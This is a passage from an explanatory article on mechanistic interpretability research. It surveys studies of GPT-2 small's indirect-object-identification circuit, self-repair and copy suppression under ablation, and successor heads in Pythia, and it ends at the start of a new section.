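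Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by running the model on the original prompt but replacing the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on a different sentence. They let the later computations run normally. The other sentence determines both signals. If it is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name to avoid is still "John", but the position to avoid is now that of the first name, where the original prompt has "Mary".

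They built six datasets this way, one for each combination of token signal (the original name, an unrelated name or the other name in the prompt) and position signal (original or inverted). The table shows what each combination would mean for the Mary and John prompt. The logit differences are averages over many prompts, in both name orders. The last two columns compare them with a rule that Wang and colleagues fitted to the results.

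| Source of the S-inhibition outputs | Name to avoid | Place to avoid | Measured logit difference | Rule | Measured minus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave | John (original) | Second (original) | 3.55 | 3.30 | +0.25 |
| Emma and Tom …, Tom gave | Tom (unrelated) | Second (original) | 2.45 | 2.31 | +0.14 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | Mary (inverted) | Second (original) | 1.77 | 1.32 | +0.45 |
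| John and Mary …, John gave | John (original) | First (inverted) | −0.99 | −1.32 | +0.33 |
| Tom and Emma …, Tom gave | Tom (unrelated) | First (inverted) | −1.96 | −2.31 | +0.35 |
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | Mary (inverted) | First (inverted) | −3.16 | −3.30 | +0.14 |

The position signal matters more than the name signal. When only the name signal is wrong, the model still favors "Mary" by 1.77 logits, or about 6 to 1. When only the position signal is wrong, it favors "John" by almost 3 to 1. When both are wrong, it favors "John" nearly as strongly as it normally favors "Mary", which suggests that these four heads control most of the choice.

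The rule treats the two effects as independent and adds them up:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Wang and colleagues report a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference.

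However, the measured value is higher than the rule predicts in all six cases, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 to the rule would cut the typical error to about 0.10. This constant would make sense if some part of the model outside the S-inhibition heads slightly favoured the right name because it was still processing the original prompt.

Even with the constant, the two signals are not quite independent, because a misleading name does more harm when the position signal is misleading too. Changing an unrelated name to the misleading one causes a drop of 0.68 if the position is right and 1.20 if it is wrong. The rule summarizes six averages well, but it doesn't describe how the name movers combine the signals.

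The position signal comes mainly from the duplicate token and induction heads, which supply hardly any of the token signal. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of those heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name stood in the other place, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. With outputs from sentences that had different names in the same places, the effect was less than 8% as large. The S-inhibition heads probably get the name from S2 itself, since the token there is "John".

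### A pointer to a name

In programming, a pointer is a value that gives the location of a piece of data instead of the data itself. Wang and colleagues use the term for how these heads pass information, and the second row of the table shows why. In that experiment, the S-inhibition outputs came from a sentence about Emma and Tom, so they could not contain anything about "Mary" or "John". The model still gave "Mary" odds of more than 11 to 1. The outputs could only indicate which position to avoid, and the name movers then read "Mary" from the original prompt.

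The circuit therefore copies "Mary" only once, in layers 9 and 10, directly from the name's position to the end of the sentence. Before that, it passes along information about the *other* name. The model picks "Mary" by ruling out that name, which is enough when there are only two.

If the queries at END indicate a position to avoid, the keys at the two names must differ in some way that corresponds to position. Otherwise, the name movers could not distinguish the name to avoid from the other one. Wang and colleagues did not trace the name movers' keys, but their results imply that the keys contain some kind of position label.

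### What counts as a place

Wang and colleagues concluded that this label doesn't depend on the names' absolute position in the text. When they used S-inhibition outputs from prompts with longer openings, which moved all the names further along, the logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before. They guessed that the signal mostly encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", which the longer openings didn't change. They called the exact content of the signals one of the most interesting open problems in their work.

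*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a different answer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. Researchers hope each direction will correspond to something a person can recognise. The study applied one to the attention output of layer 5, which contains three of the four induction heads. It removed the directions one at a time and found three that clearly affected the logit difference. All three were active on repeated tokens, but they differed in whether the earlier occurrence came before or after "and".

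This suggested that the position signal is the side of "and" on which the repeated name first stood. To test the idea without relying on the autoencoder, the researchers replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from altered prompts. In one version, they changed both names and added filler text to shift the names' absolute positions and increase the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zero is the result of deleting the attention outputs. In the other version, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43%.

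The first result is strong evidence against distance as the main signal. The second shows that "and" matters, but it fits less well with the paper's claim that the side of "and" is the whole signal. Some of the remaining 43% may come from the duplicate token heads in layers 0 and 3, whose outputs the experiment did not change. "Alongside" may also act as a partial substitute for "and" in the model.

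The wording of the prompts suggests why "and" could play this role. An induction head at the second "John" attends to the token after the first "John". That token is "and" in "John and Mary went to the store, John", but "went" in "Mary and John went to the store, John". All 15 of Wang's sentence templates join the two names with "and", so the original experiments could not have distinguished this signal from a more general signal of which name came first.

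### One direction at the end of the sentence

At S2, the model computes the signal in terms of which side of "and" a name is on. At END, the signal only has to distinguish two cases, so a single direction in the residual stream could carry it, with high values for one case and low values for the other. Makelov, Lange and colleagues looked for such a direction at END after layer 8 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They found one by calculating which change to the vector would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. They found another with an automated search for the direction that best reverses the model's answer.

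To test a direction, the researchers took two prompts that differed only in the order of the names, such as "Mary and John …, John gave" and "John and Mary …, John gave", and copied only the value along that direction from one prompt to the other. They report the fall in the logit difference as a share of its normal value. At 100%, the model on average no longer prefers either name, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.

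| What they copied at END | Fall in logit difference | Prompts where the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction from the automated search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction from the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

For comparison, Wang's fourth dataset also changes the order of the names, and its logit difference of −0.99 is a fall of 128%. A single direction therefore has about as much influence as the full output of the four S-inhibition heads. The two directions are also similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in a space of this size. The S-inhibition heads write along the direction found by the search, which lies almost entirely within the space that the name movers read for their queries.

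The same paper shows why these extra checks are necessary. The automated search also found a direction inside the MLP of layer 8 that reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, even though copying the MLP's entire activation slightly helped the model. The direction combined two unrelated parts: one that differed between the prompts but had no effect on anything later in the model, and one that could affect the output but hardly varied in normal use. Copying along this direction let the difference in the first part activate the second, through a route that the model doesn't normally use. When the researchers removed the part without any effect, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. The direction in the residual stream still reduced the logit difference by 127.5% after the same removal.

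*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) defends the search method as a way to gain insight into the task. It treats name position as a yes-or-no variable (whether the repeated name came first) and uses the method to look for that variable at seven places in the model. The two papers do agree that the model first identifies, by position, which of the two names is repeated, then uses the result to extract the other.

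In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) reached a similar conclusion from the weights. They split the OV matrix of each S-inhibition head into its 64 parts and calculated how strongly each part feeds the queries of name mover 9.9. One or two parts per head stood out. In 8.6, the strongest part was five standard deviations above the average. Deleting one such part usually reduced the gap between 9.9's attention to the right name and its attention to the wrong one by 7% to 14%, except in 7.3, where it made little difference.

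The researchers then replaced the entire output of 8.10 with a vector along the direction of its strongest part. The direction in which they scaled this vector determined whether 9.9 avoided the first or the second name. This is the most direct evidence that the position signal is independent of the names, because the vector came from the weights and contained nothing from the prompt. A similar experiment with duplicate token head 3.0 needed two dimensions. Adding or removing its signal at either name, just before the S-inhibition heads, changed which name 9.9 avoided.

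With more than two candidates, one dimension is no longer enough. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and had it predict the missing one. Varying the output of a single S-inhibition head could move head 9.9's attention only to the first or last object. When they varied three of the strongest parts together, different regions of the three-dimensional space moved attention to different objects. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. The position signal therefore seems to be a limited form of list index, of which "first or second name" is the simplest case.

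### What one direction leaves out

These experiments isolate the position signal. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only in who acts in the second clause, "John gave" or "Mary gave". This changes the name the model should avoid, so it reverses both the token signal and the position signal. The study looked for the smallest set of directions at S2 and END that would reverse the answer. On a scale from 1 (no change) to 0 (complete reversal), the best single direction scored 0.36 in GPT-2 small. Larger sets reversed the answer completely, and 13 directions at S2 alone were enough to meet the study's threshold.

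That doesn't contradict the results of Makelov and colleagues, because their prompts kept the same repeated name and changed only its place. A yes-or-no direction can represent which of two places to avoid, but not which of a hundred names. The study also found no sharp drop in importance between the directions it kept and those it discarded, so the count of 13 depends on the threshold and is not a natural size for the signal.

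Wang's experiment showed that the combined output of the S-inhibition heads contains both signals, but not which part of the output carries each one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a task in which a method has to find the features of the heads' outputs that correspond to the token signal and the position signal. The method's score depends on how closely a simple causal model with those two variables predicts the logits of GPT-2 small after an intervention.

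### Different signals for different word orders

All these measurements average over many prompts, and an average can combine several mechanisms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. The method starts from a head that attends strongly to some token. It splits the head's QK matrix into simple parts and calculates how much each earlier component contributes to the attention through each part. It then removes the largest contributions one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend to that token. The method repeats these steps for the heads that sent the signals, and so builds a circuit without needing a second prompt for comparison.

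*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already traced signals of this kind on 256 IOI prompts and confirmed by intervention that they affect the heads that receive them. The newer method gives smaller circuits, which average 85 components and 154 connections in GPT-2 small, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version. The 85 components still far outnumber the 26 heads of the original circuit, partly because the method also counts components other than heads.

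Most of the signals use a single direction of the receiving head's QK matrix, consistent with Merullo and colleagues' findings. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each of 13,406 signals from GPT-2 small. In a second check, 63% of the descriptions fitted texts where the signal was strong better than they fitted random texts. The researchers set this low bar only to distinguish meaningful signals from noise.

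In GPT-2 small, the circuits separated clearly by the order of the names. Heads received systematically different signals depending on whether the right name came first or second, which Franco and colleagues interpret as distinct mechanisms for finding it. This fits the explanation based on "and", since the word that the induction heads attend to also depends on the order. The original list of heads can still be right for both orders, because it describes which heads matter and what they have in common across prompts. But the same head may select "Mary" through one mechanism in "Mary and John" and through another in "John and Mary".

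## Why do some heads take over when others are removed, and why do some push against the right name?

The three name movers in GPT-2 small copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, which normally produces most of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for almost the whole loss.

Researchers call this kind of recovery *self-repair*. It is a problem for interpretability in general, because they often judge a component's importance by ablating it. If later components compensate, an important head can look useless.

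### The backup name movers

Wang's team kept the name movers ablated and remeasured every head's direct effect on the logits. Several heads that had previously contributed little now supplied most of the logit difference. Some were S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit. From the rest, the team kept the eight with an effect above 2% and called them backup name movers. The team calls this choice arbitrary and reports that the exact selection has little effect on the circuit's performance.

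Before the ablation, the eight backup heads behaved quite differently from one another. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 had attention patterns and outputs much like a name mover's. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copied both. Head 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and favoured that name. Head 9.7 attended to the second "John" and seemed to copy the subject of the clause, which also favours the wrong name. At least two of the eight therefore favoured "John" on an ordinary prompt, but all eight favoured "Mary" once the name movers had been ablated.

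Wang and colleagues did not find out how the heads make this change. They guessed that the redundancy came from *dropout*, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the model to zero at each step. A model that relies on a single component does badly whenever dropout disables it, so training might favour models with backup components.

### Self-repair without dropout

A year later, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, they studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole layers instead of single heads, replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts.

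For each layer, McGrath et al. compared the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of ablating the layer. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation also damages any later computation that uses the layer's output. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

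Many of the late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the top answer, but they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them changed with depth, and after an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLPs.

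McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate these two causes. An early component outputs $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the final output is $y = x + f$. There are two simple ways to make $y$ independent of whether $x$ is ablated:

$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)} \qquad\qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(backup)}$$

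With erasure, the later component always cancels the earlier one, so $y$ is zero with or without the ablation. A backup component does nothing until $x$ is ablated, and then supplies $u$ itself. If we only ablate $x$ and check whether $y$ changes, we can't distinguish the two cases. Real models show partial versions of both.

McGrath and colleagues' result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still have influenced GPT-2 small, and testing that would require training the same model with and without dropout. They conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component by accident, which would reward redundancy in much the same way as dropout.

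### The heads that lower the right name's logit

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and lower its logit. Their OV matrices have the same effect on names in general. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, their copy score is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues speculated that training produces heads that work against the right answer because they help the model to hedge. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 98% and another 2%. Raising the first to 99% and lowering the second to 1% reduces the penalty by about 0.01 if the first token comes next, but increases it by about 0.69 if the second does. Slightly lower confidence can therefore reduce the average penalty over many texts,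 even if it makes the model worse on IOI sentences, where the token it favours is nearly always right.

Hedging would explain why such heads are useful, but not how they work. It also doesn't explain why, after Wang's team ablated the name movers, both negative heads pushed less strongly against "Mary" and head 10.7 even began to favour it.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied 10.7 on ordinary web text and proposed a mechanism that accounts for most of this. Consider "All's fair in love and". The right continuation is "war", but earlier components raise the logit of "love", which has already occurred in the sentence. Head 10.7 then acts in two steps:

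1. At "and", its query matches the prediction of "love" in the residual stream, so the head attends back to the earlier "love".
2. Its OV matrix turns "love" into a lower logit for "love".

The logit of "war" is now higher relative to that of "love". The IOI task is unusual because the copied token is the right answer, so the same mechanism makes the prediction worse.

To check the first step, which depends on the QK matrix, the researchers used one token's unembedding vector, which represents a prediction of that token, as the query and compared it with keys for all the tokens in the vocabulary. In 95.7% of cases, the same token received the highest attention score. To check the second step, they calculated what the head would write if it attended fully to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most.

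The researchers repeated the test behind that second figure with a query that represented the current token instead of a prediction, and the match was much weaker. They checked this because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that just looks for earlier copies of the current token might also pass the original test.

They then measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. From each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They also restricted this to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced everything else with averages. They compared the result with ablating the head's direct effect altogether:

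$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

$D$ is the average KL divergence from the original model's predictions. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if they are identical. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.

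This result is much broader than a finding about IOI sentences, but the test keeps the head's actual attention weights on the selected tokens, so it doesn't explain how strongly the head attends to them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict exactly when or how much the head will suppress a token.

It is also unclear why such heads develop. Head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence, as the hedging theory predicts, but this could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying. A third theory is that the heads correct a built-in tendency to predict the current token again, which occurs in models that embed and unembed with the same matrix. However, McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. Those models were also trained without dropout, so this form of self-repair doesn't require dropout.

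### Why removing the name movers changes later heads

Copy suppression explains why the negative heads push less against "Mary" when the name movers are removed. If fewer components predict "Mary", head 10.7 attends less to that name and lowers its logit less. Part of the recovery therefore comes from weaker suppression.

To find out how large a part, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and compared each later component's contribution to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). A component's share of the self-repair is its own change divided by the total change:

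$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the recovery. The rest came from other components, including the backup heads, which had little effect before the ablation but raised the logit difference afterwards.

McDougall and colleagues calculated from the weights how a name mover's output changes the queries of later heads. When a name mover copies a name, negative heads attend to that name more and backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name mover reverses both changes. The negative heads then suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more, so both raise the logit difference.

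The backup heads must be responding to something in the name movers' output, but it is mostly not the prediction of "Mary" itself. The researchers tested this by removing only the part along "Mary"'s unembedding vector from the outputs of the name movers and 10.7, and passing that change on to the queries of the later heads. This barely changed what most backup heads contribute to the logit difference. The researchers could not identify what else in the name movers' output reduces the backup heads' attention to "Mary". The negative heads respond partly to the prediction of "Mary" and partly to something else.

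### Many partial causes

The IOI task is narrow, and McGrath's experiments removed whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated heads one at a time on ordinary text in several model families. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

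They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. When a single head was ablated, later components could make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so that the prediction improved. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation.

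One cause was layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length just before the unembedding. If ablating a head makes the stream shorter, the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. With $S$ for the divisor before the ablation, $S'$ for the divisor after it, and $\Delta DE$ for the change in the head's direct effect, the change in the logit is

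$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Small changes in the divisor can have a large effect because they apply to the whole logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution, even though no later head or MLP has changed its output.

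Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough because dividing self-repair by a small direct effect can give extreme values, and they had to limit the percentages to between 0 and 100.

Individual MLP neurons also cause some of the repair. Like the late MLPs in McGrath's experiments, some neurons lower a logit that an earlier head has raised, and lower it less when the head is removed. A few neurons often account for a large share of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most important one compensated for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. But the important neurons differ between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

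Rushing and Nanda also propose a more speculative explanation, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which each layer refines a provisional answer held in the residual stream. Several heads may be able to move a name, and the earliest one that receives the signal to do so might also write a signal that the name has been moved. If that head is ablated, the second signal is missing when a later head reads the stream, so the later head may move the name instead.

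Some evidence from GPT-2 small supports this hypothesis. On more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. They also start moving names if researchers give them the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. However, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired this way, so the hypothesis can't describe every head. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be too basic or too complicated for several heads to share.

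### Ablation as a dose

In the October 2026 preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that there is a single explanation after all. They claim that the components that seem to compensate always respond to the ablated signal in the same way, and that when ablation changes the size of the signal, the response changes in proportion.

To test this, one has to vary the signal gradually instead of just deleting it. The researchers take pairs of prompts that require opposite answers. For the component they intend to disturb, which they call the core, $a$ is its activation on the prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt. The midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ contains what the two prompts have in common, and $\Delta = a' - a$ is the difference between them. They then set the core to

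$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *dose*. A dose of +1 leaves the core unchanged, 0 removes everything that distinguishes the two prompts, and −1 replaces the core with its value from the partner prompt.

Any ordinary ablation also corresponds to a dose. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ gives $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$. Suppose a core has an activation of 3 on one prompt and −1 on its partner, so $m$ is 1 and $\Delta$ is −4. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −0.5, which pushes the model partway towards the opposite answer. If the activations are 3 and 1 instead, zero ablation gives a dose of −2, twice that of a complete swap. Zero ablation can therefore disturb the signal by very different amounts on different prompts, which might account for some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

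At each dose, the researchers measure the contribution $E$ of a later component, or how much the model's preference for the right answer falls when they replace that component's activation with its value on the partner prompt. They run the partner prompt at the same dose, so the core always favours each prompt's own answer to the same degree. Their proposed law is

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

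The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the core provides no signal. The slope $\gamma$ is how much that contribution changes as the core's signal gets stronger. A component with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, which contributes less as the signal gets stronger, and one with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes the signal on.

The main experiments used true-or-false questions in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On true statements, one neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B contributes −2.94 in the intact model, so it pushes against the right answer. Removing the core's signal (a dose of zero) leaves the neuron's own contribution of −1.78. The difference, −1.16, is its slope, which measures its response to the core. A researcher who only removed the signal would see the contribution rise by 1.16 and might conclude that the neuron had begun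 to compensate, even though it still pushes against the right answer and its response to the core never changed.

Of 81 components that the core could influence in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so these proportions don't apply to the models as a whole.

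A straight line also predicted contributions at doses left out of the fit, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted them better, so the linear law is an approximation, and it holds only for doses between −1 and +1. But the smooth response is evidence against the idea that most of these components stay inactive until the signal disappears and then switch on.

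### Does the law explain the backup name movers?

For the IOI task, Ahmad and colleagues used heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and made the partner prompt by swapping the two names. They tested the ten heads in layers 10 and 11 that they considered part of the circuit, with 300 prompt pairs at each dose. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | Slope γ | Follows the law? |
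|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup; favoured "John" before the ablation | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup; copied both names | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Not in their circuit | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No; curved response |
| 11.9 | Backup; copied both names | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup; resembled a name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
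| 10.6 | Backup; resembled a name mover | −0.012 | No; no clear response |
| 10.1 | Backup; resembled a name mover | −0.004 | No; no clear response |

The slope of 10.7 is more than twice the combined slopes of the other six successful heads, so the law works best for the head that copy suppression had already explained. The failure of 11.10 also fits copy suppression. When 10.7 has lowered the logit of "Mary", 11.10 has less to suppress, so its response depends partly on what 10.7 does. Once Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear.

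The law fits the backup heads less well, and only four of Wang's eight follow it. Of the other four, heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, and 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the core, so changing the core can't affect them. (The preprint also labels 11.6 a backup head, but it isn't one of the original eight.) The idea of a spare copy seemed most natural for the four backup heads that most resembled name movers, but only one of them, 10.10, follows the law, and its slope is about a fiftieth of 10.7's.

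The experiment may also have missed what these heads respond to. If the name movers write a general signal that some name has been copied, as the iterative inference hypothesis suggests, that signal would be the same on both prompts of a pair, so it would be part of the midpoint $m$ and stay constant at every dose. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out heads that barely respond in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

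The count of seven also depends on how the researchers analysed the data. All ten heads passed when they measured the heads' contributions against a different reference, although the predictions for the doses left out of the fit were less accurate. When they excluded the undisturbed model from the original analysis, two heads no longer passed, and 8.10 began to pass even though it comes before the core and can't respond to it. The preprint is also new, so other groups have had little time to check it.

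The two accounts of self-repair conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rushing and Nanda's erasing neurons, and the heads that suppress copies, fit Ahmad's description of components that respond to a signal before anyone removes it. The accounts still differ on layer normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked on the true-or-false task, but their main intervention exchanges one normal activation for another, which need not shorten the residual stream as deletion often does. They also have not tested the law on ordinary text, where most prompts have no obvious partner with the opposite answer. So far, the evidence supports a common mechanism behind only part of self-repair.

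### What a small ablation effect can show

If ablating a head barely changes the output, the head may not matter, or later components may have compensated for its loss. The name movers are the clearest example of compensation. Ablating all three together reduces the logit difference by only 5%, although they write "Mary" more strongly than any other heads in the intact model.

Ablation can still help find circuits despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers usually need to know only whether a component belongs in the circuit, and the most important components tend to have much larger effects than the rest. If later components compensate for half of a large effect, the head will still stand out. But different amounts of self-repair can change which heads near the threshold a researcher includes. On narrow tasks such as IOI, where the compensation can be almost complete,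 ablation can miss even the most important heads.

Some interventions can reduce the problem. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream vector most, or keeping layer normalisation fixed while ablating. Path patching to the logits also helps, because it keeps the other heads from compensating.

A head's direct effect can mislead in the opposite way. If a later MLP always erases most of what the head writes, its direct effect may be large even though it hardly influences the final answer. The direct effect is also zero for a head that influences the answer only through other heads, as the S-inhibition heads mostly do. Before concluding that a head doesn't matter for a task, researchers therefore need to check its direct effect and its effect on later heads, and to ablate it together with the heads that might replace it. Wang and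 colleagues' completeness test does this joint ablation systematically, by removing the same sets of heads from the circuit and the whole model and comparing the results.

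## How do successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday"?

Most heads in the IOI circuit help choose a name, and the name movers then copy the token they attend to. A successor head that attends to "Monday" instead raises the logit of "Tuesday", which may not occur in the text, so the model's weights must encode the order of the days. Gould and colleagues studied this mechanism in head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B, whose successor score is eight times that of the next-best head in the model.

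### From token to successor

The effective OV circuit starts with the embedding matrix and MLP0, which turn "Monday" into a vector. The OV matrix of head 12.0 transforms that vector, and the unembedding then gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day.

This path leaves out whatever layers 1 to 11 add to the stream at "Monday" and whatever later layers do with the head's output. It is still a natural place to look because researchers can study MLP0's output without putting "Monday" in a sentence. In Pythia models, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so MLP0 receives only the token's embedding and its output for "Monday" is the same in every text.

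Either MLP0 or the head could be doing the incrementing. To find out which, Gould and colleagues gave Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 short prompts ending in a token with an obvious successor. They then predicted the next token from the model's state just after MLP0 using the tuned lens, a trained conversion that approximates the best predictions a model could make after a given layer. The lens predicted the successor less than 1% of the time. It mostly completed common word pairs, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday".

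The head therefore doesn't receive a finished prediction of "Tuesday" from MLP0. Gould and colleagues conclude that the head is critical for succession, which is slightly stronger than the control supports. The control shows that MLP0 is not enough, but it doesn't test whether another component could replace the head if it were removed.

MLP0's output encodes the current token, but in a different form from the one the unembedding reads. The researchers trained a linear map between the two forms, and it recovered the right token for 97.4% of 1,000 tokens not seen in training. A successor head therefore has to convert the token into the form the unembedding reads and, at the same time, move it one place along its sequence.

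### Splitting a token into its place and its sequence

One OV matrix increments numbers, months, days and several other sequences. That would be easier if the model represented "February" as a combination of "second" and "month", and "Tuesday" as a combination of "second" and "day". The head could then change "second" to "third" and leave "month" or "day" unchanged.

Gould and colleagues tested this idea on the output of MLP0. Write $r(i, s)$ for that output when the token is number $i$ in sequence $s$. The hypothesis is that it splits into an index part and a sequence part:

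$$r(i, s) = v_i + v_s$$

If so, one should be able to take the index from one token and the sequence from another. The researchers trained two linear maps, $\pi_N$ to extract the index and $\pi_D$ to extract everything else, with the condition that the two always add up to the original vector. Swapping then works like this:

$$\hat{r}(i, t) = \pi_N\, r(i, s) + \pi_D\, r(j, t)$$

If the index comes from "February" and the sequence comes from "Friday", the result should be the vector for "Tuesday". The maps were trained to produce a vector that is close to the true vector for "Tuesday", decodes to the token "Tuesday", and causes head 12.0 to write what it writes for the real "Tuesday".

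The swapped vectors decoded to the right token for all 500 pairs held out of training, though the tokens in them had probably appeared in other pairs. Roman numerals were a harder test because the researchers had left them out of the data entirely. Combining the index of "III" with the sequence of "one" gave "three", and combining it with "January" gave "March". The swaps failed only for I, V and X, which are also letters. The model treated "I" as the ninth letter of the alphabet, so its index gave "9", "ninth" or "September". For V and X, the corresponding numbers were 22 and 24.

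In informal tests, the index map also extracted numbers from words that don't belong to any sequence. Combining the index part of "triangle" with the sequence of "1" gave "3", and using "week" instead of "triangle" gave "7".

The split worked less well when Gould and colleagues passed the swapped vectors through head 12.0. The top token was the correct successor for 90% of the held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the Roman numeral combinations.

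| Index from | Sequence from | Decoded directly | After head 12.0 | Correct successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VII | "1" | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| IV | "Monday" | Thursday | Friday | Friday |
| III | "one" | three | fourth | four |
| VI | "1" | 6 | VII | 7 |
| II | "January" | February | CS | March |

In the third and fourth rows, the head's output was at the next position but in the wrong sequence. The same happened with "one" and every Roman numeral other than I, V and X. The 12.5% figure therefore understates how much of the index survives. Gould and colleagues suggest that the index map also picks up some information about the sequence, which direct decoding ignores and the head amplifies. The "VII" in the fourth row supports this, since the head seems to have detected that the index came from a Roman numeral.

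So there is good evidence that the model has an index that different sequences share, but weaker evidence that $\pi_N$ isolates exactly what the head reads.

### Ten features for the last digit

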